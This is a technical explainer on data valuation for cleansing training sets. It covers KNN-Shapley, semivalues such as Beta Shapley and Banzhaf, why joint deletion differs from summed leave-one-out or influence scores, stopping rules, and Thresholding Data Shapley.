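The exact calculation is easy for nearest-neighbour models, in which the K most similar training examples vote on the label of a new case. Jia and colleagues define the utility for one validation example as the number of correct votes divided by K:

V(S) = (correct labels among the K nearest examples in S) / K

Sort the n training examples by distance from the validation example, with 1 the nearest and n the farthest. Let mᵢ be 1 if example i has the right label and 0 otherwise. Provided n is at least K, the Shapley values are

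φ(n) = mₙ / n

φ(i) = φ(i + 1) + [(mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / K] × min(K, i) / i

The calculation starts at the farthest example and works inward. The farthest example gets a vote only if fewer than K others were added before it. In a random order, this happens with probability K/n, and the vote is worth mₙ/K, so its Shapley score is mₙ/n.

Comparing example i with its neighbour i + 1 gives the difference between their scores. Replacing i + 1 with i changes the vote only if fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer examples are already present, and the change is then (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K. The number already present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, so the probability that it is below K is min(K, i)/i.

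Suppose K is 2 and there are four training examples:

| Example, nearest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | right | wrong | right | right |
| Shapley value | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| LOO score | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods identify the mislabeled example, but they score the correct examples differently. Leave-one-out gives each correct example a score of zero because another correct example would take its place if it were removed.

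Shapley values add up across validation examples, so a training example's value for a whole validation set is the average of its values for each validation example. The only substantial computation is sorting the n training examples once per validation example, and each sort takes time proportional to n log n. Jia and colleagues ran the method on up to ten million examples and found it up to a thousand times faster than Monte Carlo estimation.

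Their utility can score S too low when it holds fewer than K examples. With K equal to 5, a single correct example counts as only one fifth right, although a model that stored only that example would answer correctly. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) instead divides by the number of neighbours present and gives the empty set the accuracy of a random guess. The calculation takes the same time, and the new scores were better at finding wrong labels on most of the datasets tested. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) removes the need to sort by letting every training example within a fixed distance vote, which makes the time proportional to n.

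Many nearest-neighbour models give closer neighbours more weight, which makes exact Shapley values much harder to compute. For n training examples and K neighbours, Jia and colleagues' method for the weighted case takes time proportional to nᴷ, or about 10¹⁵ steps for 1,000 examples and five neighbours. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) reduced this to n² for classifiers, if the weights are rounded to a few levels and the utility measures only whether the vote gives the correct label.

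Regression remained unsolved because the prediction is a weighted average, and the total weight it divides by changes from subset to subset. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, solved this by grouping subsets whose neighbours have the same total weight. In their example, four training points have weights 2, 1, 1 and 2 and targets 6, 3, 8 and 4. The true answer is 5, and K is 2. Four of the six pairs have a total weight of 3. Their predictions differ, so their utilities cannot simply be counted, but they can be summed in a single step because all four predictions divide by 3. The weighted errors of the pairs are 0, 5, −4 and 1, so their utilities add up to −(0 + 25 + 16 + 1)/9. With this grouping and a table that all the examples share, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, n. For 100,000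 training examples and five neighbours, one validation example takes 8.5 seconds.

Exact values also show how inaccurate Monte Carlo estimates can be. Lyu and Peng gave a Monte Carlo method the same computing time as their exact one, with ten validation examples. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.93 for 150 training examples and 0.34 for 100,000. As with the crude version of SGD-influence, though, the rough scores were good enough in use. They found targets that Lyu and Peng had deliberately corrupted just as well as the exact scores did, and deleting examples by exact score gave no clear advantage.

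The nearest-neighbour method is fast, so developers may use it as a stand-in for another model, often on features from a pretrained neural network. The scores then describe the nearest-neighbour model, and how well they carry over to the other model is uncertain in each case. Ghorbani and Zou valued data from the 22 British health centres with three different models on ten cancer prediction tasks. The rank correlation between the values from logistic regression and nearest neighbours averaged 0.32 across the tasks and was −0.17 on one of them.

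*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method's basic insight directly to other models. A decision tree's prediction depends mainly on the training examples in the same leaf as the input, and a graph neural network's prediction for a node depends mainly on the nodes within a few steps of it. The algorithm considers only subsets of these relevant examples, and trains on each distinct subset once even when many validation examples need it. If examples outside the relevant set have some influence, the error in an example's score is at most half their combined effect on its marginal contribution, because each outside example comes before the scored example in only half of all orders. Yang and colleagues caution that not every model is local in this way, and a neural network in which every example affects every parameter is an obvious problem.

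### Weighting the subset sizes

The LOO score and the Shapley value belong to a family of scores, the semivalues, which differ only in how much weight they put on each subset size. Write Δₛ(z) for the average marginal contribution of z to subsets of s other examples. A semivalue is

score(z) = p₀Δ₀(z) + p₁Δ₁(z) + … + pₙ₋₁Δₙ₋₁(z)

The weights p₀ to pₙ₋₁ add up to one and are the same for every example. The Shapley value sets each of them to 1/n, while the LOO score puts all the weight on pₙ₋₁. Every semivalue satisfies Ghorbani and Zou's three conditions, but only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency.

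Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley has two settings, α and β, that move the weight around:

pₛ = C(n − 1, s) × B(s + β, n − 1 − s + α) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, which generalises the reciprocals of binomial coefficients. Beta(1, 1) is the ordinary Shapley value. Increasing α gives more weight to small subsets, while increasing β gives more weight to large ones. Beta(1, β) therefore approaches the LOO score as β grows.

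The Banzhaf value, which comes from a 1960s analysis of voting power, gives every subset the same weight, so pₛ = C(n − 1, s)/2ⁿ⁻¹. Nearly all the weight goes to medium-sized subsets because there are far more of them than very small or very large ones. With 1,000 examples, subsets of 450 to 550 examples get about 99.8% of the weight.

The table compares five semivalues. The middle columns assume a training set of 1,000 examples, and the last two give the scores in the games above.

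| Semivalue | Weight on the smallest tenth of sizes | Weight on the largest tenth of sizes | Harmful duplicate a | Useful example p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0% | 100% | 0 | +0.050 |
| Beta(1, 16) | about 0% | 81% | −0.011 | +0.035 |
| Shapley | 10% | 10% | −0.067 | −0.075 |
| Banzhaf | about 0% | about 0% | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 81% | about 0% | −0.099 | −0.185 |

Only Beta(1, 16) has the right sign for both examples. It puts most of its weight near the full training set, but keeps enough on smaller sets to detect a duplicate's effect. These are exact scores in tiny games, but in practice the contributions to large subsets are small and hard to measure. Kwon and Zou flipped the labels of 10% of the examples in training sets of 200, and compared the marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled examples at each subset size. They were far apart at small sizes, but above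 about 150 examples they were indistinguishable in all the datasets shown.

This was Kwon and Zou's reason for favouring small subsets, and their detection results support it. They flipped 10% of the labels in 15 datasets, trained logistic regressions and measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. The average F1 score was 0.458 for Beta(16, 1), 0.411 for the ordinary Shapley value, 0.228 for Beta(1, 16) and 0.178 for LOO. When they deleted examples and retrained, however, the ordinary Shapley value did slightly better than the rest. Kwon and Zou explain that deletion starts from the full training set, so contributions to large subsets matter more.

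Putting weight on very small subsets has another drawback, which *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* illustrates with a five-neighbour classifier. Adding a cluster of randomly labelled examples far from the validation examples reduced the total Shapley value of the original data by over 25% but did not change the original data's Banzhaf values. In a subset of fewer than five examples, even a very distant one counts as a neighbour, and the Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight.

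Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, recommend the Banzhaf value mainly because its ranking is the most robust to randomness in training, but it is also easier to estimate. They train one model on each of many random training subsets, then score an example by the average utility of the subsets that contain it minus the average utility of those that do not, so every model helps to score every example. They prove that no other semivalue can be estimated as such a difference of averages.

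## Why is removing many examples not the sum of removing each?

LOO scores, Shapley values and other semivalues assign a single number to each training example. Data cleansing often involves deleting many low-scoring examples together and retraining once, which is called joint removal. The result can differ greatly from what you would expect from the individual scores, because an example's effect depends on which others remain in the training set.

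The gain from a deletion is the utility after it minus the utility before it, so deleting one example gains minus its LOO score. For two examples a and b,

gain from deleting both = gain from deleting a + gain from deleting b + interaction

interaction = V(D without a and b) − V(D without a) − V(D without b) + V(D)

The accuracy gain from removing a group of examples is the sum of the gains from removing each one alone, plus an interaction term for every subgroup of two or more. For ten examples, that means ten single gains and 1,013 interaction terms.

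### Harmful examples that hide, useful examples that overlap

The interaction is positive when harmful examples mask each other's effects. In the game with two harmful duplicates, deleting either copy alone left the utility at 0.7, but deleting both raised it to 0.9, so the whole gain came from the interaction.

The interaction is negative when useful examples can replace one another. Let g be a large batch of photographs with almost no night scenes, and let a and b be two similar batches taken at night. Adding either a or b to g provides enough night scenes, but adding both makes the model give them slightly too much weight.

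| Subset | none | g | a | b | a, b | g, a | g, b | g, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Deleting either a or b alone raises the utility from 0.80 to 0.82, so each has a LOO score of −0.02. Deleting both would lower the utility to 0.70, because the model would again have almost no night scenes. Adding the two separate gains to 0.80 gives 0.84, so the interaction is 0.70 − 0.84 = −0.14.

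The best choice is to delete only one batch. Once a is gone, b's LOO score in the smaller training set is 0.82 − 0.70 = +0.12, so a developer who recomputes the scores will keep b.

Shapley values lead to a different mistake. Over the six orders of arrival, a contributes 0.12, −0.02, 0.10, 0.10, −0.02 and 0, an average of about +0.047. Batch b has the same value, so the developer deletes neither and misses the small gain from deleting just one. Any score that assigns equal values to equivalent examples has this limitation, because a cut-off on that score deletes both a and b or neither.

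The original LOO scores do not sum to the total loss, but scores recomputed after each deletion do. The total loss from deleting a and then b is a's score in the full set plus b's score in the set without a, or −0.02 + 0.12 = 0.10. The same holds for any number of deletions in any order.

### How well summed influence predicts group removal

Influence functions estimate LOO scores without retraining, and the estimated effect of deleting a group is the sum of its members' estimates. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested these sums on logistic regressions for five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and links between chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups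 were random, but most contained similar examples or examples with strong influence in the same direction, which should make the sums least accurate. They then retrained the model without each group to measure the actual effect.

The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. Part of this agreement probably comes from the hundredfold range of group sizes, since deleting a quarter of the data usually changes a model more than deleting 0.25% of it. But the sums also ranked natural groups well. In a dataset of sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86.

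The predicted effects were usually too small, but this pattern did not hold for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. Cleansing looks for these harmful groups, so a developer cannot assume that the real gain will be at least as large as the predicted one.

Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which the summed influence and a much more accurate estimate of the group's effect had opposite signs. They could not explain why the sum tracked the group's effect so much better on real datasets, and they left open whether it would do so for neural networks. Bae and colleagues later found almost no correlation between their influence estimates for random groups of MNIST images and the results of retraining, which suggests that the sum is often unreliable for neural networks.

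Some of the error in a sum comes from the individual estimates rather than from interaction between examples. Influence functions ignore how the curvature of the loss changes when an example is removed. *Rescaled Influence Functions* corrects each estimate for this change before adding the estimates together. In linear regression, the correction divides each estimate by one minus the example's leverage. The paper tested this on logistic regressions for five image, text and audio datasets, deleting groups of 0.1% to 5% of the examples, including clusters of similar ones. The corrected sums closely matched the results of refitting, while ordinary influence usually underestimated the effect.

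The accompanying theorem compares the corrected sum with a Newton step that accounts for the whole group. They differ by at most a constant times the square of the number of deletions, multiplied by a measure of how much the examples' effects on the model overlap. This overlap is often small in models with many features, because two examples often affect nearly separate directions, but it is almost complete for near-duplicates.

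### Clusters in linear regression

Linear regression has an exact formula for joint removal, which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, use to study when rankings fail. In the notation of the single-deletion formula, deleting a group S gives

β(−S) = β − (XᵀX)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ (I − H_S)⁻¹ e_S

Here X_S holds the inputs of the deleted examples and e_S their residuals. The matrix H_S has the leverages of those examples on its diagonal. Its other entries are the cross-leverages hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xⱼ, which measure how much the label of one example affects the model's prediction on the other. The influence function replaces (I − H_S)⁻¹ with the identity matrix. Exact LOO scores keep the leverages but ignore the cross-leverages.

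Adding a second copy of the wrong point (4, 4) to the four-point example above gives a fitted line with a slope of 1.30. Deleting one copy raises the slope to 1.47, and deleting both restores the true slope of 2.00. The shifts from deleting each copy alone add up to 0.32, but deleting both together shifts the slope by 0.70.

Hu and colleagues call this amplification. If the training set contains c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, then deleting all of them shifts any prediction c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times as much as deleting one. In the example above, h is 0.35 and the ratio is 4.3. With ten copies of leverage 0.09, the ratio would be 91. Koh and colleagues derived a similar formula for logistic regression and related classifiers.

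Hu and colleagues call the opposite effect cancellation, where deleting a group achieves less than deleting part of it, as with the two night batches. They look for the most influential subset, meaning the k examples whose joint deletion changes a chosen quantity the most. In cleansing, that quantity would be validation performance. They prove that two simple procedures can fail, the second of them in two ways:

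- Ranking by influence can miss even the single most influential example, because it ignores leverage. In one of their illustrations the influence function ranks an ordinary point first, although deleting a high-leverage point changes the prediction more.
- Ranking by exact LOO scores can miss the best pair because of amplification. Two near-duplicates with large residuals have the highest individual scores, but two high-leverage points with smaller scores have a larger joint effect.
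- Ranking by exact LOO scores can also fail through cancellation. The two examples with the highest scores can have a smaller joint effect than the first one alone.

Adding exact LOO scores is safe when every cross-leverage is zero, but a single non-zero cross-leverage can be enough to make it fail. Hu and colleagues prove that such failures exist by putting errors in the labels of two examples (or two sets of copies), choosing the relative size of the errors, and measuring the prediction at a point between those examples. The proofs therefore don't show how often a ranking would fail on ordinary data.

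Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) use less contrived cases in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. In one, they generated 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1, then added ten points far to the right and well above that line. The fitted slope is 0.52 with the ten outliers and −0.99 without them. Both the influence ranking and the exact LOO ranking put some ordinary points in the top ten, and deleting either top ten left the slope positive. As long as most of the outliers remain, they keep the slope positive, so each one seems to matter little. Statisticians have called this masking since at least the 1980s.

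Influence scores can also miss a single outlier. Huang and colleagues added one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) to a similar set of 1,000 points. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the added point, so its residual and influence score are tiny, although deleting it changes the slope from about 1 to about −1. Exact LOO scores identify this point, but they would miss a close pair of such points. Huang and colleagues prove that as two nearby outliers move further from the rest of the data, the sum of the effects of deleting each one tends to zero, while the effect of deleting both generally does not.

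### Re-scoring after each deletion

Hu and colleagues compare one-pass ranking with an adaptive version, which deletes the top example, refits the model, recomputes the scores and repeats. They prove that, for two deletions, the adaptive version avoids the cancellation failure they describe if the best pair includes the most influential single example. After the first deletion, a second example's new score is positive only if deleting it as well would increase the total effect.

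They also tried both methods on a regression that predicts the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on waveform data, and a small neural network for MNIST. The adaptive method found groups with a larger average effect for every dataset and group size. On artificial data with two clusters of 50 examples whose errors pointed in opposite directions, the two methods performed about equally up to 50 deletions. After that, the adaptive method was clearly better, because the original scores had been computed with the removed cluster still in the training set.

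These experiments measured how much deleting a group shifted the model's output on test examples. They are evidence that re-scoring finds more influential groups, but not that it raises held-out accuracy. Huang and colleagues' results are similar. In the case with ten outliers, re-scoring chose exactly those ten points, whether it used influence or exact scores.

The computation needed to re-score after each deletion depends on the model. In linear regression, a simple update gives the exact LOO scores after each refit, so k deletions take about k times as much work as one pass. Other models must be retrained for every exact score. For 10,000 examples and 100 deletions, one-pass scoring takes about 10,000 training runs, and re-scoring after every deletion takes about a million. Influence functions reduce this to one run per deletion, plus the calculation of the scores. For neural networks,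 Hu and colleagues used five times as many runs because they averaged over five models to reduce the randomness of training. They also used further approximations to keep the experiment manageable. They suspect that any more accurate method will need more computation.

Re-scoring also cannot correct a bad first choice. In the amplification case, the adaptive method first deletes one of the near-duplicates with large residuals and never selects the high-leverage pair. Huang and colleagues found no realistic failures when they re-scored with exact effects, but they had an easier problem: finding any small group whose deletion would reverse a conclusion. Hu and colleagues looked for the most influential group of a given size.

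For cleansing, the more serious problem is that re-scoring may never start. If two harmful examples are duplicates, both have LOO scores of zero, so a rule that deletes examples with negative scores stops before deleting anything. Re-scoring handles useful examples that overlap, but it can find harmful examples that mask each other's effects only if at least one already has a negative score. Hu and colleagues suggest detecting clusters with a second-order approximation, which includes terms for pairs of examples. For c copies of an example, part of this estimate grows with c squared, so it can detect effects that a sum of single scores understates.

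### Duplicate groups

Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?*, study fixed scores for models in general. Their theorems are about choosing the best k examples to keep. They find a case where both LOO and Shapley scores fail, even though the developer knows the exact utility of every subset.

The construction uses a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. The test cases come in several types, and the classifier gets a type right once the training set contains one example of it, so more examples of that type add nothing. Suppose there are eleven types, with ten identical training examples each, and one type is 1% more common in the test set than each of the others. The developer must keep ten of the 110 examples.

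An example contributes only if it comes before its nine copies in a random order. This happens a tenth of the time, so its Shapley value is a tenth of its type's share of the test. The ten copies of the most common type therefore have the highest values, and a developer who keeps only those ten gets a model that is right on 9% of the test cases. Keeping one example of each of the ten most common types would give 91%.

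Each example has copies, so every LOO score is zero and ranking by LOO amounts to choosing at random. Here, a random choice would cover about 63% of the test on average. In a second construction, Patel and colleagues add many rare types, and random choice fails too. They prove that either method's share of the best possible utility can shrink in proportion to 1/k. Choosing examples at random with probability proportional to their Shapley values fails in a similar way.

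Greedy selection avoids the problem because it adds the example with the largest marginal contribution at each step, and once it has added one copy, the others contribute nothing. In experiments reported in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026), ten examples chosen by Shapley value covered 6.0 of the ten clusters in a dataset, compared with 9.7 for greedy selection.

Much of this failure disappears when a developer deletes only a few examples. Keeping ten of 110 examples means deleting 100, but deleting any nine leaves at least one example of every type and does not lower accuracy. Cleansing becomes dangerous when a developer deletes everything that seems useless, because removing every example with a LOO score of zero would delete the whole training set in this case.

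### Bounded curvature

The duplicate groups satisfy two conditions that usually make selection easy. The utility is monotone, meaning that adding data never lowers it, and it has diminishing returns, also called submodularity: an example adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it. Under these conditions, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best utility for a given size. Fixed scores need a third condition, which limits redundancy. Patel and colleagues express it through the curvature κ:

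κ = 1 − the smallest ratio, over all examples, of V(D) − V(D without z) to V({z}) − V(none)

The ratio compares what z adds to all the other data with what it adds on its own. A curvature of 0 means every example contributes the same amount whatever else is present. A curvature of 1 means at least one useful example adds nothing when all the others are present, as is true of any duplicate.

Patel and colleagues prove that when κ is below 1, selecting by LOO reaches at least 1 − e^(−(1−κ)) of the best utility, and selecting by Shapley value reaches at least 1 − e^(−(1−κ)²). They first show that each score is within a fixed factor of the example's marginal contribution to any subset, which makes selecting by score an approximate form of greedy selection.

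In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential-Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove a simpler guarantee of (1 − κ)² for semivalues, including Shapley values. This guarantee is always at least as strong as the other Shapley bound, because 1 − e^(−x) is never larger than x.

| Curvature κ | LOO, Patel and colleagues | Shapley, Patel and colleagues | Semivalues, Chi and colleagues |
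|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 47% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are worst cases, and actual selections can do much better. The lower Shapley percentages in the middle columns come from the proof technique and do not mean that LOO selects better. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) also gives small curvature as the condition under which Shapley selection works well. When Chi and colleagues tested this by making training examples progressively more interchangeable, the mean accuracy of selections by Shapley, Beta Shapley and Banzhaf scores fell from about 0.74 to 0.59. The procedure may also have removed useful information from the data, which would account for some of the fall.

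The guarantees do not transfer directly to cleansing, because if adding data never lowers the utility, no training example is harmful and deleting one cannot help. But the same conditions limit the damage from deleting useful examples by mistake. With diminishing returns, an example matters at least as much after other deletions as it did in the full set, so the loss from joint removal is at least the sum of the LOO scores. By the definition of curvature, κ, the loss is at most that sum divided by 1 − κ. With a curvature of 0.5, deleting a group lowers the utility by between one and two times the sum of its LOO scores.

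A theory that assumes diminishing returns can describe the overlap between useful examples, but not harmful examples that hide one another. In the game with two harmful duplicates, a contributes −0.2 when added to g alone and 0 when added to g and b together. Its contribution rises as the set grows, which diminishing returns rule out.

### When contributions grow or turn negative

Patel and colleagues show that learning can break the condition in simple cases. A model might classify numbers between 0 and 1 as above or below one half, setting its threshold midway between the closest training examples on either side. If all its examples come from one side, it gives the same answer every time and is right half the time. Another example from that side adds nothing, but the first example from the other side raises accuracy by at least 0.25. Even greedy selection can do badly if groups of examples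 become useful only once they reach a certain size, and that size varies and is hidden.

These jumps become rarer when the training set already covers most of the problem. For the threshold model, Patel and colleagues prove that with m random training examples, the largest violation of diminishing returns above that core averages at most 4/m. They also found that violations shrank as the core grew, both in a logistic regression on a standard benchmark and in a small neural network that separates threes from fives. In NCSA's *Machine Learning Seminar* (2026) at the University of Illinois, Patel presented a version of the result for uniformly stable algorithms, whose predictions change little when one training example changes. Cleansing starts from the full training set, so it usually stays in this safer range unless it removes nearly all the examples of some kind.

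The paper's last theorem drops the assumption that more data never hurts. The training examples are split into k layers, each with one correct example and many wrong ones. A set passes a layer if the correct example is the only one it contains from that layer. Its utility is the number of consecutive layers it passes, starting from the first. With 10,000 examples in 100 layers, greedy selection reaches the maximum utility of 100 after at most a million evaluations. Any method that chooses all its evaluations in advance reaches an average utility of at most 6 with the same number of evaluations.

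A method that fixes its subsets in advance fails because a subset gives no information about the second layer until it passes the first, and none about the third until it passes the second. Greedy selection finds the correct examples layer by layer, but a method with fixed subsets would have to guess them. LOO, Shapley and influence scores, in their standard forms, all fix their subsets in advance.

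The theorem's advantage applies to building a training set from nothing and does not extend to cleansing. The full training set has a utility of 0 because its first layer contains wrong examples, and deleting any single example leaves it at 0. An algorithm that deletes one example at a time and re-scores would have no information until it had deleted 99 wrong examples from the first layer. The construction also differs greatly from ordinary learning, where one bad example rarely destroys the value of all the others.

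Patel and colleagues recommend removing duplicates first, checking that the data cover every part of the problem, and then ranking by score. They also suggest scoring clusters or data sources instead of single examples. Removing duplicates before computing LOO scores gives the best result in both small games. In the game with two harmful duplicates, the copy that remains has a LOO score of −0.2, so the developer deletes it too and reaches 0.9. In the game with two night batches, the one that remains has a score of +0.12, so the developer keeps it and reaches 0.82. Scoring each pair as a unit also finds the harmful duplicates, but it keeps both night batches and stays at 0.80. With real data, the developer has to decide how similar two examples must be to count as duplicates, and examples can affect a model in the same way without looking alike.

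## How is a ranking turned into a set of deletions?

A ranking puts the training examples in order but leaves open how many of them to delete. Developers can settle this by trying several numbers of deletions and comparing the retrained models on the validation set, as Namba and colleagues did for every scoring method they tested. Written out in full, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the labelled examples at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
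2. Train a model on the whole training set and record its validation performance.
3. Score every training example by its effect on validation performance.
4. Sort the training examples from the lowest score to the highest.
5. Delete the lowest-scored examples in increments, such as the lowest 10 and then the lowest 20, and retrain the model after each increment.
6. Choose the number of deletions with the best validation performance. If no deletion beats the original model, keep all the data.
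7. Measure the chosen model once on the test set and compare it with the model from step 2.

Step 5 usually takes far less computation than scoring. With 1,000 training examples, trying every tenth cut-off up to 300 deletions takes 30 training runs, while exact LOO scores take 1,001. If 30 runs are too many, the developer can try more widely spaced cut-offs first, then search more finely. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) uses this approach for a related problem, finding a group of training examples whose deletion changes one particular prediction. The method deletes ranked examples in blocks of 10% of the training set, splits the group it finds into smaller blocks, and deletes one example at a time once the group has fewer than 100.

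Namba and colleagues ran ten trials with different random splits, and the best number of deletions differed from trial to trial, so a developer should not reuse the number from one split on another.

Hara and colleagues skipped step 6. They deleted preset numbers of images and reported the test error for each. On MNIST, the error improved significantly for up to 1,000 deletions. This is a reasonable way to study a scoring method, but a developer who chose the number of deletions with the lowest test error would need a new test set.

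### Stopping rules

A simple alternative to step 6 is to delete a fixed share of the data. *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (2020) tested this rule on BERT, a pretrained language model, by training it on film reviews and applying it to electronics reviews. It used 200 electronics reviews to score the film reviews, deleted the 1% with the most negative scores and retrained the model. Accuracy rose and loss fell on 1,800 other electronics reviews.

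Deleting a fixed share of the lowest-scored examples requires only one retraining, but it removes the same number of examples even if none of them are harmful. In *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (2025), the training examples are recorded runs of a system that a controller learns to steer. The controller's final score, where higher is better, was about −16,000 with all the data and −37,000 after random deletion of 20%. Deleting the lowest-scored 20% gave −49,000 with leave-one-out scores and −222,000 with Shapley values. Every deletion lowered the score, so a developer who compared these results with the original model would have deleted nothing.

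Another rule is to delete every example with a negative score. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, tested it with Shapley values for nearest-neighbour classifiers. In a set of 10,000 film-review sentences, 1,452 had negative values, and deleting them raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%. Yang and colleagues then sorted the sentences by value into 20 equal groups, deleted one group at a time, and found that 4,548 sentences with positive values were also harmful. Deleting these too raised accuracy to 89.8%.

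Yang and colleagues attribute the misleading positive values to subsets smaller than 10, the number of neighbours that vote in their classifier, because even distant examples vote in such subsets. A correct vote adds to the utility and a wrong vote adds nothing, so these subsets can raise an example's score but never lower it. They therefore propose a calibrated score that ignores small subsets. With their settings, each validation example gives a nonzero score to only the 20 training examples nearest to it. The table gives the average accuracy over nine datasets.

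| Rule | Ordinary Shapley values | Calibrated values |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Delete the lowest 10% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| Delete the lowest 20% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Delete the lowest 30% | 86.4% | 89.8% |
| Delete all negative scores | 86.5% | 89.6% |

With either score, deleting all the examples with negative scores did about as well as deleting the best fixed share of examples. The paper's main text doesn't describe a test set separate from the validation set, so overfitting may account for part of the gains.

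A threshold other than zero is hard to set in advance. Yang and colleagues estimated the ordinary Shapley value at which deletion stopped helping, and it ranged from 0.000016 to 0.00074 across datasets. The average Shapley value also shrinks as examples are added to the training set, so a threshold of −0.001 might flag 50 examples out of 1,000 and none out of 100,000. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) found in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* that adding noise to the validation set compresses nearest-neighbour Shapley values toward zero, so fewer examples fall below a fixed negative threshold even though the training data are the same.

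Choosing the best point on the validation curve avoids these problems of scale and can reveal a sudden drop in performance. Brajovic and colleagues deleted CIFAR-10 images in order of Banzhaf value and beat random deletion until about half the images were gone. After that, the ranking estimated from 10,000 models performed well below random deletion, while one estimated from only 1,000 models stayed slightly above it. In the film-review data, deleting 60% of the examples gave the best result, so the best share to delete varies by dataset. However, choosing a point on the curve uses the validation set a second time.

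### One-shot deletion and re-scoring

The seven steps score the examples only once, so the scores don't reflect how each deletion changes the effects of the remaining examples. Re-scoring after each batch of deletions accounts for these changes.

Namba and colleagues ranked training examples by LOO score on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish from eight measurements. They deleted the lowest-scored examples in batches of 1 or 100 and recomputed the remaining scores after each batch. Ranking all 1,000 training examples takes about 500,000 training runs with batches of 1 and about 5,500 with batches of 100. Batches of 1 gave a slightly lower test error for the four models that finished, by 0.004 to 0.019 on errors of about 1.6, but these gaps are smaller than the variation between trials. The fifth model, a neural network, would have taken more than a week with batches of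 1.

Re-scoring also lets the developer stop when no remaining example has a negative score. *DIVINE* (2021) re-scored after every deletion to make models fairer. On three datasets unfairness fell steadily over the first ten deletions, but on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, no negative scores were left after two deletions. This stopping rule can end deletion too early, as in the game with two harmful duplicates.

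Re-scoring between deletions may change little. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) removed the 5,000 training examples, out of 50,000, that an attacker could most easily identify as training data. Removing 100 at a time and re-scoring 50 times gave almost the same result as removing all 5,000 at once, because more than 80% of the deletions were the same. These scores measure privacy, so the result may not carry over to accuracy, but it is a reason to compare the two sets of deletions on a small sample before re-scoring on the full dataset.

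### Thresholding Data Shapley

Ordinary Shapley scoring uses much of its computation on examples that are clearly useful or clearly harmful. Thresholding Data Shapley, a method by Namba and colleagues, concentrates on the uncertain ones. It uses an algorithm from *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016), designed to find every option whose unknown average reward is above a fixed threshold. The options are called arms, and each pull of an arm returns one noisy reward. Locatelli and colleagues compare finding every arm above the threshold to an exam, and finding the best few arms to a contest.

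Each training example n is an arm. To pull it, the algorithm puts the training set in a random order and trains two models, one on the examples before n and one on the same examples plus n. The reward Φₙ is the second model's validation performance minus the first's. Its average over all orders is the Data Shapley value φₙ, so every pull gives a noisy estimate of that value. The algorithm works as follows:

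1. It pulls every arm once.
2. It computes an index Bₙ for every example and pulls the arm with the smallest index, choosing at random between ties.
3. It updates that example's average reward and repeats the second step until it runs out of time or reaches a set number of rounds.
4. It returns the examples whose average reward is at or below the threshold.

The index is

Bₙ = √Tₙ × (|φ̂ₙ − τ| + ε)

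Here Tₙ is the number of times the algorithm has sampled example n, φ̂ₙ is the average of those samples, τ is the threshold, and ε is a tolerance. The error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√Tₙ, so √Tₙ times the distance to the threshold measures how clearly an example falls above or below it. The example with the smallest index is the most doubtful. Without ε, an example whose estimate equalled τ would have an index of zero, and the algorithm would sample it again even after thousands of samples.

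Suppose τ is −0.01 and ε is 0.01:

| Example | Samples Tₙ | Estimate φ̂ₙ | Index Bₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.012 | 3 × (0.002 + 0.01) = 0.036 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.030 | 1 × (0.040 + 0.01) = 0.050 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.060 | 2 × (0.050 + 0.01) = 0.120 |

The algorithm samples example 1 next because that example's estimate is so close to the threshold, even though example 1 already has the most samples. If the estimate stays at −0.012, the algorithm switches to example 2 once example 1 has 18 samples.

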